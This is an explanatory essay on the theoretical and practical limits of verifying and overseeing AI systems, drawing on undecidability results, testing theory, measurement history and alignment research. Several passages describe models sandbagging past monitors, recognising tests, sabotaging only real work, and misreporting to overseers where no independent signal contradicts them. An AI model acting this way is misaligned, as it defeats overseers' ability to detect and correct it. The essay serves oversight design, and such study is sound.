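Researchers disagree about what this means for AI. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argued that a general method for keeping such a system under control would also solve Turing's halting problem. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replied that Rice's theorem doesn't in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral. Fox thinks certainty may well be possible for some kinds of system and some traits, such as letting people switch the system off.

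The theorem has two limits. It applies only to an algorithm that must handle every program, so it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program. If a patch counts down from ten before it charges the card, anyone can prove that the countdown finishes. The theorem also applies only to a checker that always gives the right answer, and a company can use one that sometimes rejects good patches. Such a checker could accept only patches written in a restricted language, in which the only way to charge a card is a function that blocks a second charge for the same order. If that function works, the checker would never approve a patch that double-charges, though it would reject sound patches written in any other way.

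### The supervisory tower

Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to systems that change and to the systems that supervise them. In a supervisory tower, the first supervisor verifies a safety property of the AI system that people want to control, a second verifies the first, and so on. Each supervisor rewrites itself over time and is Turing-complete, meaning it could run any program given enough time and memory.

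The argument begins with a single system that replaces itself with a new version according to a fixed rule. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for a broad class of rules, no algorithm can decide for every starting system whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged. This is another application of Rice's theorem, where the behaviour is keeping the same safety status after the next update.

Theorem 8 applies this result to the supervisors. The first supervisor may work correctly today, but no general algorithm can establish that it will still do so after it next updates itself. A second supervisor could check the first, but it also updates itself, so it has the same problem. However many supervisors are added, the top one remains uncertified. According to Corollary 5, the regress is a single obstacle that recurs unchanged at every level.

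A company might respond by using a supervisor simple enough to certify. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a simple supervisor can examine only a limited part of a system's behaviour, and an update can always change something outside that part. If the supervisor runs 40 tests, the new version could behave exactly as before on all 40 and double-charge on a forty-first case. A supervisor that could follow everything the system might do would need to be as powerful as the system, and the theorem would then apply to the supervisor too. On this view, debate between AI systems and similar methods fall somewhere between these two kinds of supervisor, and nothing in that range avoids both problems.

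### Gaps in the argument

One of the paper's central conclusions is false as stated. According to Corollary 4, no algorithm can take a system already known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe. But the proof relies on systems whose current safety is unknown. In the paper's example, a system is safe if it answers every input, and the updated version answers only one input. If the current version is known to be safe, the next version will be unsafe, so an algorithm that always replies "no" is always right.

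The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose each version handles each job the way the previous version handled the next job on the list, and safety concerns only job 1. Knowing that the current version handles job 1 safely does not help decide how it handles job 2, which is how the next version will handle job 1, so the same difficulty arises. The corollary therefore needs a stronger assumption about how the system changes, so it covers fewer systems.

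Theorem 8 also treats the future of a particular supervisor as undecidable, which misapplies the term. Undecidability is a property of an infinite collection of questions. For a single yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, and the only difficulty is finding out which, which a proof can do. Gödel showed that for any given system of proof, some individual truths cannot be proved in it, but Theorem 8 does not imply that the reliability of a company's actual supervisor is one of them.

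The assumption that supervisors rewrite themselves matters even more. Gumbau Mezquita gives a reason why an adequate supervisor must be Turing-complete, but no reason why it must rewrite itself. A test suite doesn't rewrite itself, and a company can freeze an AI judge so that it doesn't either. Turing-completeness also isn't a sign of general intelligence, since a one-page interpreter for a very simple programming language can be Turing-complete.

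The dilemma is weaker than it looks for a similar reason. A supervisor needs to match the system's power only if it has to work everything out unaided. If the system supplies a proof, a much simpler supervisor can check it, as a proof kernel does. Interactive proofs extend this to some questions too large for the supervisor to check directly.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a gatekeeper without such help. A proposed update's behaviour can depend on the gatekeeper's decision. For example, the update can run a copy of the gatekeeper on itself and become harmful if the copy approves. The paper proves that no gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can both accept every available improvement and reject every other update. Allowing the gatekeeper to decide at random, with a limited chance of error, doesn't help. But if the evaluation has a fixed length and the number of proposals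 is finite and known, the gatekeeper can check them all. It then never accepts an update that fails to raise the score, although this guarantee covers only what the evaluation measures.

### Containment and proofs supplied by the system

Every real computer is finite, which seems to offer a way around the impossibility theorems. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They propose building alignment into a model's architecture and requiring every model to stop after a finite number of steps.

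Gumbau Mezquita replies that finite systems present difficulties of their own. Chess has a finite number of positions, about 10⁴⁴, but no computer could examine them all. And although one finite system could in principle be checked exhaustively, no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite systems. Both points are correct, but a company only needs to certify the system it runs, and it can have that system designed to be easier to check. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the difficulty arises in the worst case and not for every specification.

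The preprint also considers how developers might contain a system that they can't certify in general, and what each method costs.

- Shielding: a fixed monitor allows only actions that it can evaluate in a limited language. Developers can similarly restrict self-modification to a small set of permitted changes. The impossibility result may then no longer apply, but the system loses some of its ability to improve.
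- Proof-carrying code: the system must attach a proof of safety before it acts. Checking is fast, but the system can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex.
- Limited planning: the system looks only a few steps ahead, so it can't foresee long-term consequences.
- Boxing: the system has no access to outside networks or machinery, so it can do less.
- Supervision by other AI systems: the supervised system gives up nothing, which in Gumbau Mezquita's view is why this method doesn't contain the problem at all.

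For a system that changes, proof-carrying code means stopping after each update until a checker has approved the new version. Suppose the checker is a kernel outside the system's reach, and a new version starts only after the kernel has accepted a proof that it is safe. If the first version is safe, every later version that runs is also safe, provided that the kernel is sound and the specification is right. Gumbau Mezquita thinks the method only prevents a new version from acting before it has been checked, because nothing guarantees in general that the next check will succeed. But safety doesn't depend on the next check succeeding, since a version without an accepted proof never starts, and so nobody has to predict whether future versions will be safe.

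Under this arrangement, the impossibility result means that some safe improvements never run and the system may eventually stop improving, which limits its usefulness but not its safety. The lack of a formal specification of safe behaviour is still the more serious obstacle for language models.

### Passing every test and failing the next

Most oversight relies on tests rather than proofs, and Gumbau Mezquita has a separate argument against tests. Suppose the jobs a system might receive are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the tests after update t cover jobs 0 to t. A system whose version t does all of those jobs correctly and every later job wrongly would pass every test, yet always fail on the next job. Nobody who sees only the test results could distinguish it from a perfect system. This is Proposition 1, and a later theorem extends it to any method that examines a finite set of cases,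 fixed in advance, and approves a system that gets them all right.

Gumbau Mezquita doesn't claim that such a system is likely to arise by accident. The construction requires it to stay correct exactly as far as the tests reach, and to move that boundary after every update. If the company instead draws test cases at random after it has fixed the version, the system can't be built around them. When a system fails on a share p of all jobs, the chance that it passes n random ones is:

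(1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 0.1% and n is 3,000, this comes to 5%, which is why the 3,000 faultless patches earlier gave a limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence. The calculation requires no information about how the system works, so it is equally valid for a simple script and a general AI.

Random testing also shows that the imagined system might matter little in practice. If customers' jobs follow a fixed pattern, the share of jobs numbered above t shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the system fails fewer and fewer customers even though it never stops violating its specification.

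The bound holds only if the test cases resemble the jobs the system will do and the system doesn't recognise that it is being tested. It doesn't protect against a backdoor triggered by a single account number, because an attacker can use that account every time.

Updates bring back the problem of repeated attempts. If 100 successive versions all fail on exactly 0.1% of jobs, about five of them will pass. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) studies gates that classify each change as safe or unsafe. Such a gate should keep approving good changes while its total number of wrong approvals stays bounded, however long it runs. According to the paper, a companion proof shows that no classifier can do both when safe and unsafe changes overlap in what it measures. All 18 classifier configurations that the researchers tried failed. *Information-Theoretic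 Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) calculates that over a million updates, a classifier could deliver the equivalent of at most about 87 accepted improvements, compared with about 500,000 for a gate that relies on proofs.

A company can reduce the overlap, though, by testing later versions on more cases. Suppose it allows a 3% chance of wrongly approving the first version, a quarter of that for the second, a ninth for the third, and so on. Its chance of ever approving a version that fails on at least 0.1% of jobs then stays below 5%, however many versions it tests. The first version must pass about 3,500 fresh cases without a failure, the hundredth about 12,700 and the thousandth about 17,300. A version that fails once in 100,000 jobs would still pass the hundredth test 88% of the time, so improvement needn't stop. The company has to count rejected versions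 too, and it needs a reliable way to mark thousands of cases.

### What an evaluator can tell apart

Mahran's theory makes no assumption about self-modification. It describes an evaluator by how it partitions its inputs into groups. The evaluator can tell two inputs apart only if they are in different groups.

| Patch | When the connection drops | When the customer clicks twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charges once | Charges once |
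| 2 | Charges once | Charges twice |
| 3 | Charges twice | Charges once |
| 4 | Charges twice | Charges twice |

A test that only drops the connection groups patches 1 and 2 together and patches 3 and 4 together. An evaluator is sharper than this test if it separates every pair of patches the test separates and at least one more. A test that only clicks twice groups patches 1 and 3 together and patches 2 and 4 together. Neither test is sharper than the other, because each separates patches that the other doesn't.

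Suppose the company uses the connection test to find out what its coding model can notice. It shows the model each patch and asks for a new patch that behaves the same way. A model that can't tell patch 1 from patch 3 gives the same reply to both. No reply is right for both, so the model must fail at least once (Theorem 9). If the model answers at random, it has at most a one-in-four chance of getting both right, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing so ten times in a row.

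Passing is less informative, because a model that notices both kinds of fault and one that notices only dropped connections can both pass, and their replies may be identical. Theorem 7 generalizes this. A model at least as sharp as its evaluator makes enough distinctions to pass any test the evaluator can mark, as long as every question has an acceptable answer. It can also imitate a model that notices no more than the evaluator does.

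Corollary 11 combines the two theorems. If the evaluator tries every input, a pass shows that the model separates at least as much as the evaluator does, but never how much more. A failure shows that the model misses something, but only if the model was trying to pass.

The problem remains even with a better evaluator. Suppose the model detects double clicks but acts as if it doesn't, and the company adds a double-click test. The model will now fail on patches 2 and 4, but so would an honest model that had never detected the fault. Behavioural tests cannot distinguish a weaker model from a perfect imitation of it. A company therefore can't prove from behaviour alone that its model lacks an ability, such as hiding a backdoor.

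Perfect imitation is demanding because the model has to know exactly how the weaker one would behave. Mahran cites a 2025 experiment by Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel, who told models to underperform on purpose while a monitor read their reasoning. The monitor caught most of the attempts that lowered the score, even when the models knew about it and were trying to hide what they were doing. It missed 16% to 36% of those attempts when the models knew about it and 2% to 6% when they didn't.

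Changing a model can also reveal what testing it can't. Tice and colleagues (2025), whose work Mahran also discusses, added random noise to models' weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, but when the researchers had told models to underperform, it significantly raised their scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The noise probably disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the underlying ability.

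### When a probe finds nothing

The same asymmetry affects probes. If a probe gives different readings for two patches, the model's activations must differ, but they may also differ when the readings are the same. In the earlier example, patch B had activations (2, 3) and the new patch had (3, 1), but both scored 1.5. Mahran's Corollary 16 shows that a probe's failure to detect a distinction proves there is none only if the probe preserves all the information in the activations it reads. A probe that reduces thousands of numbers to one score loses almost all of that information.

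A probe can provide evidence even when it doesn't flag a report. In the earlier calculation, the probe missed 27 of the 100 lies among 100,000 reports, so the absence of a flag lowers the chance that a report is a lie from 0.1% to about 0.03%. That figure may be wrong for a new kind of lie.

### Signals that the model can't control

Mahran's last two results are more useful to somebody designing an oversight chain. Under Proposition 21, an added monitor helps only if it separates at least one pair of inputs that the existing monitors all merge. A second connection test adds nothing to the first, while a double-click test lets the company distinguish all four patches. This is the exact counterpart of the measured overlap between judges' errors. However, the theory leaves out random mistakes. Averaging several verdicts from the same judge may improve the result, even though it makes no new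 distinctions. A monitor that can separate two patches may still give the wrong verdict on both.

Proposition 23 concerns a model that controls one of the signals its overseers use. Suppose the coding model delivers patch 4, which has both faults, along with a report that can describe it as any of the four patches. The company also runs the connection test, which the model can't influence. If the report describes the patch as patch 1 or 2, the test result contradicts it, because patch 4 fails when the connection drops. But if the report describes it as patch 3, the report agrees with the test result, and the company will wrongly believe that the patch is safe when customers click twice.

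In general, the model can deceive its overseers only about differences that its own signal could reveal but that no signal outside its control detects. If the company adds a double-click test, it will rule out all three false descriptions. Both tests are simple, and the model may understand the code far better than the engineers do. The result therefore favours anchors, because it depends on which differences the independent signals detect rather than on how intelligent the overseers are. It also weakens Gumbau Mezquita's dilemma, since a weak supervisor can still limit what a strong system hides.

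The result requires the company to compare the signals and reject any combination that no real patch could produce. It also requires the model's deception to leave the other signals unchanged. The bank's records and any log the model can't write to meet that condition. A probe meets it only to the extent that the model can't shape the activations the probe reads. An explanation in the same text as the answer doesn't help, because the model writes both.

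### A chain that is short but ungrounded

The four patches illustrate Mahran's point that a chain of judges fails for lack of grounding, not because of its length. If each new judge distinguishes more of the patches than the one before, the chain needs at most three steps to reach a judge that distinguishes all four. But somebody still has to establish that the final judge makes those distinctions.

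In an appendix, Mahran explains why earlier judges can't verify the last judge, which leaves nothing inside the chain that can. Suppose an earlier judge merges patches 1 and 2. If the last judge's replies for the two patches look different to the earlier judge, it can learn that the last judge separates them. But it can't learn from its own marking whether those replies are right, because it would have to accept the same answers for both patches.

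This argument assumes that the earlier judge sees only the patches. The last judge could also supply the exact sequence of clicks that makes patch 2 charge twice, and the earlier judge could run it and count the charges. Mahran's theory allows for this, because a patch accompanied by evidence is a new input, and a judge that cannot tell two patches apart may still be able to when it sees the evidence. An engineer can also create patch 2 by deleting the double-click protection from patch 1, and then knows which is which without relying on a judge. In both cases, the support for the last judge comes from outside the series of judges, and the company has to trust the test run or the engineer.

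### Which endings remain possible

These results restrict the two stronger ways of ending the regress, which are a known bound on the remaining error and an outright certificate of safety. A company can still accept patches by a fixed rule without consulting another judge, or move its trust to something easier to inspect.

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem and the supervisory tower | A certificate from one algorithm that is always right about every system and its updates | A proof about one system, or a gate that refuses some safe updates |
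| Proposition 1 | A certificate based on finitely many tests, and an error bound if the system can adapt to those tests | An error bound from random cases that resemble real use |
| Corollary 11 and perfect imitation | A certificate, from behaviour alone, that a model lacks an ability | A bound on how often the model fails at its actual work |
| Corollary 16 | A certificate of absence from a probe that loses information | A measured error rate for the kinds of case tested |
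| Propositions 21 and 23 | None of the four endings | Moving trust to a signal that the model can't control |
| The ungrounded chain | A certificate for the last judge that rests only on the judges below it | An error bound from answers known by other means |

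## Can an anchor be trusted without a further check?

A company that uses a test run to support the last judge in its oversight chain has to rely on the test run. Philosophers and scientists have long argued over whether anything can be relied on without further support, though they have mostly discussed eyesight, thermometers and detectors rather than AI.

### What a reading needs before it supports a verdict

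Suppose the payment test ends by printing "1". This supports approving the patch only if it means that the provider recorded a single charge after the connection dropped. That interpretation could be false, because the test may have cut the connection too late or counted charges on the wrong account. The digit alone needs no support, but it can't justify a verdict without an interpretation that does.

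Philosophers trace this dilemma to Wilfrid Sellars, whose 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* attacks what he calls the Myth of the Given. This is the idea that people can know some facts without knowing anything else, and that every other claim must ultimately be checked against these facts.

Specialists in measurement make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* separates an instrument's indication, such as the digits on its display, from the measurement outcome, such as the claim that an object weighs 20 grams, plus or minus 1 gram. Inferring the outcome from the indication requires assumptions about the instrument, its surroundings and its calibration, so the same indication can lead to different outcomes under different assumptions.

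Sellars thinks a report can be reliable without expressing knowledge. A person might say "This is green" whenever a green object is in view under normal conditions, much as a thermometer responds to temperature. The report then has some authority, because anyone who hears it can infer that something green is there. But for the speaker to have knowledge, Sellars thinks, they must also recognise the report's authority, which means knowing that such reports are a reliable sign of green things.

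This seems to restart the regress. To know the reports are reliable, the speaker needs earlier observations. But those would apparently count as knowledge only if the speaker already knew the reports were reliable. Sellars replies that the earlier observations did not have to be knowledge at the time. The speaker only has to remember them now and be able to offer them as reasons.

The company could do something similar with its test. Suppose it ran the test on every patch for a year without knowing whether the results meant anything, and released all the patches anyway. By December, the bank's records would show which patches had charged customers twice. A failed test logged in January could then help the company judge how good the test is, even though nobody was entitled to rely on that result in January.

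This removes the endless series, but the company still needs other knowledge, since it now relies on the log and the bank. Sellars accepts this need. He rejects both a foundation that needs no support and a circle, two of the options in Agrippa's trilemma. In his view, inquiry is rational because it corrects itself and "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once".

### Is it enough to be reliable?

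Reliabilists drop the demand that a person recognise a report's authority. Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not the believer can show that the process is reliable. David Armstrong had already embraced the comparison with thermometers in 1973. A small child who sees a dog knows that there is a dog, even with no opinion about whether eyesight is reliable. On this view, the regress never starts, and a test that gives the right result 99% of the time is a good basis for accepting patches even if nobody has measured that rate.

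That may be true of a company that already has a good test, but a company that is choosing one needs evidence. Suppose it can buy either of two lie detectors. One judges 95% of reports correctly and the other 50%, but the company can't tell which is which. If it tosses a coin and gets the better one, a reliabilist can say that its later beliefs about the reports are justified. But when it makes the choice, the company should plan for an expected accuracy of only 72.5%.

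An anchor can't supply evidence of its own reliability. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver who trusts her fuel gauge without ever having checked it. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right again. After many readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. If a reliable gauge is enough to give her knowledge, every step seems legitimate, yet she would have reached the same conclusion with a broken gauge. A company makes the same mistake if it counts every patch that passes its test as one the test judged correctly.

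### Judging a detector by its results

Scientists have the same problem when they build an instrument to detect something for the first time. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have found gravitational waves, which are ripples in space, using large metal bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018), a sociologist who studied these researchers for more than 40 years, revisits a problem he named the experimenter's regress. Running such an experiment takes skill, so the only reliable sign that a team has done it properly is that it gets the right result. But the right result depends on whether there are detectable waves, which is what the team is trying to find out.

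An argument about whose detector works can therefore go on forever. In Collins's account, the negative results alone didn't defeat Weber's claims; certain scientists also worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, describes this as breaking the circle by an agreement from outside the experiment.

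Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replies that researchers can calibrate an instrument on something they already understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a new spectrometer, which measures the wavelengths in light. Hydrogen gives off light at well-known wavelengths, so if the spectrometer reproduces them, researchers have more reason to trust its readings of an unknown substance. They can also look for an expected distortion. For example, when chemists had to dissolve a sample before measuring it, they could check that the solvent's own spectrum appeared in the result. The encyclopedia adds that no combination of such strategies guarantees a correct result.

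Physicists calibrated the metal bars with electrical pulses. Collins points out that Weber could have rejected this calibration, because one can dispute whether a pulse affects a bar the way a gravitational wave would. Collins claims only that calibration need not have settled the matter, not that Weber's critics were irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* gives Franklin's answer that the case is unusual. In most experiments the substitute signal is clearly adequate, and where it isn't, researchers work hard to establish that it is.

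In AI oversight, whether a substitute signal is adequate depends on what the company wants to detect. If an engineer deletes the double-click protection from a correct patch, the patch will charge customers twice, and a test that counts the charges measures what the company cares about. Lies are harder to test for. Researchers who calibrate a probe on lies they told the model to tell are using a substitute signal, and the probe that Cooney and colleagues examined did little better than chance on models trained to hide something. Collins's objection to Weber would have been correct in that case. Franklin's reply works for payments, but the problem Collins raised, though unusual in physics, may be normal in deception detection.

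Physicists later tested the whole process of detection, including the people, by having colleagues secretly insert fake signals into the detectors, much as a company might plant a fault to test a judge. Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It* describes one such signal, which set off an automatic alert that woke Jonah Kanner, then a graduate student, one night in September 2010. Collins followed the analysis of two of these fakes and found that the data alone still weren't decisive. The scientists also had to agree on assumptions and procedures that no calculation could prove.

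On 14 September 2015 the detectors picked up a signal that convinced almost everyone in the field, and Collins himself believed it within days. He leaves open whether nature forces such agreement in the long run. But researchers can now judge a detector by whether it finds gravitational waves, because they no longer dispute that there are waves to find. The University of Glasgow's *Gravitational wave detectors can now ‘autotune’ signals to harmonise the heavens* reports that they have also used some of the loudest signals to develop a new way of calibrating the detectors.

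### Thermometers without a standard

Early makers of thermometers had no trusted readings to calibrate against. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) is a history of how scientists managed without them. They first had to find a temperature that stays fixed. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, recounts that the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776, when even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking the dissolved air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before boiling. Scientists got a dependable fixed point only by specifying the pressure and the vessel, and by putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water.

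Two fixed points on a thermometer don't determine the scale between them. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book, compares thermometers that all read 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. To find out which is right, a scientist would need to know how each liquid expands with temperature, and measuring that requires a thermometer already known to be right.

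De Luc tried to calculate the true temperature instead. Equal amounts of water at 0° and 100° should mix to give 50°, so the best thermometer is the one that reads closest to 50° in the mixture. Mercury thermometers came closest. But the calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which John Dalton denied, and nobody could check that assumption without a trustworthy thermometer.

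In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault applied a weaker test. If a type of thermometer shows true temperatures, thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. He therefore varied design details that shouldn't matter, such as the glass in mercury thermometers, and compared the readings.

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
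| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

The two mercury thermometers agree at 100° because that is a fixed point. In the last row they differ by 6.5 degrees, so at least one must be wrong, even if the true temperature is unknown.

In an air thermometer, the pressure of the enclosed air shows the temperature. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, so that at 0° the pressures were 763 and 583 millimetres of mercury. In the hottest comparison the pressures rose to 1,697 and 1,297 millimetres, giving readings of 339.68° and 339.39°. That gap of 0.29 degrees was the largest in the series, and Regnault decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100°.

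The comparison needs almost no theory of heat. It assumes that a real quantity has only one value in a given situation, which Chang calls the principle of single value. The test can therefore reject a type of thermometer but can't prove that one is right. Like the no-knowledge alarm for AI judges, it depends on disagreement. Thermometers that were all stuck at 20° would agree perfectly, and only a check against the fixed points would reveal the fault. Two types of thermometer could each pass the test and still disagree with each other. And since someone can always think of another detail to vary, Regnault had to judge when he had varied enough.

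He even used a mercury thermometer as part of his air thermometer, to measure the temperature of the air in its thin tubes. He had shown that mercury thermometers were unreliable at high temperatures, but the tubes were cooler and held little air, so an error there hardly affected the result.

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Researchers use a standard that they know may be imperfect to build a better one, which can then correct the first. NYU's slides give an example from Fahrenheit, who wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of fluids, but the vessel he mixed them in also affected the result. The remedy is to repeat the experiment, starting each time with the vessel at the last mixture's final temperature. Suppose the fluids alone would settle at 60°, and the vessel's temperature counts for a tenth of the result. If the vessel starts at 50°, the mixture comes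 out at 59°. A second run, with the vessel at 59°, gives 59.9°, and a third gives 59.99°. The results approach 60° even though nobody knew that value in advance. Not every series of corrections converges, and a faulty thermometer could make this one converge on the wrong value.

Different kinds of instrument can also support one another. In 1837 Claude Pouillet used a thermocouple, which measures temperature through an electric current, to find the freezing point of mercury. NYU's slides report that it gave −40.5°C and that six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of this. The thermocouple also agreed with an air thermometer. None of these instruments had been proved accurate, but it would be a strange coincidence if such different devices all had the same error.

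### Applying the comparison to AI

A company can apply Regnault's test to its own anchors. For example, it could ask three teams to each write a payment test from the same specification, then run all three tests on the same patches. Wherever the results differ, either a test is wrong or the specification is ambiguous. Von Klinski and colleagues compared lie detectors in much the same way. On one model, probes trained on different examples of lying gave such different readings that they can't all have been measuring the same thing.

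Agreement between anchors is stronger evidence when the anchors could have failed in different ways. The payment test and the bank's records could have, as could Pouillet's thermocouple and alcohol thermometers. If three tests share one faulty imitation of the payment provider, they can all be wrong for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

Psychological testing may be a closer comparison than thermometry, because people, like models, can react to being tested. Psychologists also check whether different procedures for measuring the same attribute give consistent results. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a questionnaire can fit a statistical model well even if no one has established what it measures. Denny Borsboom defines a test as valid if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. By that definition, a lie detector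 is valid only if lying is a real state of the model and changes in that state change the score. If the score changes with obedience instead, the detector isn't valid, even if many similar detectors agree with it.

Thermometers also affect what they measure. A cold thermometer cools a cup of tea slightly, but by a fixed rule, so scientists can correct for it. A model that recognises a test may change its behaviour in ways that nobody can calculate. If three teams each write a set of test tasks, and a coding model that sabotages only real patches recognises them all, it will behave well on all three sets. The readings will then agree, and the sets will pass Regnault's comparison without detecting the sabotage.

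The model may need only a small clue to tell what a test is for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI agent writes a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file `scheming_test.py`. The model under test could learn the test's purpose from the name. A human researcher probably wouldn't make that mistake, so a human reviewer might not look for it.

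### Assessing what nobody can measure directly

Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI examine a plan to have AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Each generation of agents would help establish whether the next is safe to use. All this research would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation isn't scheming.

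No measured outcome can anchor that estimate in advance, because developers can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests, probes and models with planted flaws, and somebody has to judge how much the results reveal about the system. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is systematically flawed on such questions. If they are right, a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that the assessment is sound, and training agents to win that approval would teach them to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

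Researchers who automate alignment work acknowledge part of this. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. It calls these measurements "only proxies for deployment misalignment" and warns that the results may not carry over to research that is harder to supervise. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

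The assessment can be wrong even when every result in it is right. Suppose a new model passes ten studies designed to reveal scheming. A model that isn't scheming would always pass, and so would a scheming model that could recognise tests. A scheming model that couldn't recognise them would pass each study half the time. The researchers put the chance that a scheming model could recognise tests at 10%, so they correctly report, for each study, that a scheming model had a 55% chance of passing.

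The ten studies are not independent, because a scheming model that recognises tests would pass all of them. If there is a 10% chance that a scheming model recognises the tests, its chance of passing all ten is at least 10%. If the researchers initially thought that the model was as likely to be scheming as not, the probability that it is scheming after passing all ten is about 9%. Someone who treated the studies as independent would multiply the ten chances of passing together, get 0.25%, and put the probability of scheming at about 1 in 400. The correct probability is more than 30 times higher, and more studies of the same kind could never bring it below 9%. Research into whether models can recognise the tests would be more useful, because reducing the chance of recognition from 10% to 1% would lower the probability of scheming to about 1%.

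This is the same problem as overlapping errors between judges, but here the errors overlap between whole studies. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse when AI agents do the research. Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make related mistakes, and they may produce so many studies that nobody can trace all the shared assumptions.

Their argument also gives reason to doubt that successive correction will work for AI as it did for thermometry. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether. They eventually gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory. Physicists could be wrong for decades without serious harm, but an overoptimistic safety assessment might lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

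This is a good reason not to depend on correction after release, but some correction is still possible. A company can refund a double charge and improve its test. Developers can compare what their proxies predicted with what happened in use, as long as the systems are too weak to do much damage. They then have to assume the next system will resemble the earlier ones, which is least safe when the new system is better at recognising tests.

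### Findings that are easy to check

Optimists reply that many oversight findings are hard to discover but easy to verify. Finding a request that makes a coding assistant insert malware might take millions of attempts, but anyone can then send the request and examine the code. Explanations of a model's behaviour can also be easy to check. If a researcher claims that a particular phrase in the prompt makes the model give a wrong answer, others can remove the phrase and see whether the answer changes. Developers can therefore leave the search to an AI agent they don't trust, just as a kernel can check a proof from an untrusted prover. They can also train agents to search better, because successes are easy to score.

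This seems right for many discovered faults. If a patch produces two charges in the provider's test system, the company can reject it without consulting another judge. Other findings are harder to verify. Malware is often recognisable when it runs, but people may disagree about whether advice is harmful, and developers often leave that decision to an AI judge.

A safety assessment also has to support the claim that something is absent, which behaviour alone can't prove. If an agent searches for a month and finds nothing, the company has to estimate how likely the agent was to find a flaw if there was one, for example by planting flaws for the agent to find.

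Some researchers hope to break complicated claims like this into simpler ones that people can verify separately. The company would still have to combine the answers. In the example of the ten studies, verifying each one would leave the probability of scheming at 9%, because none of the studies was wrong.
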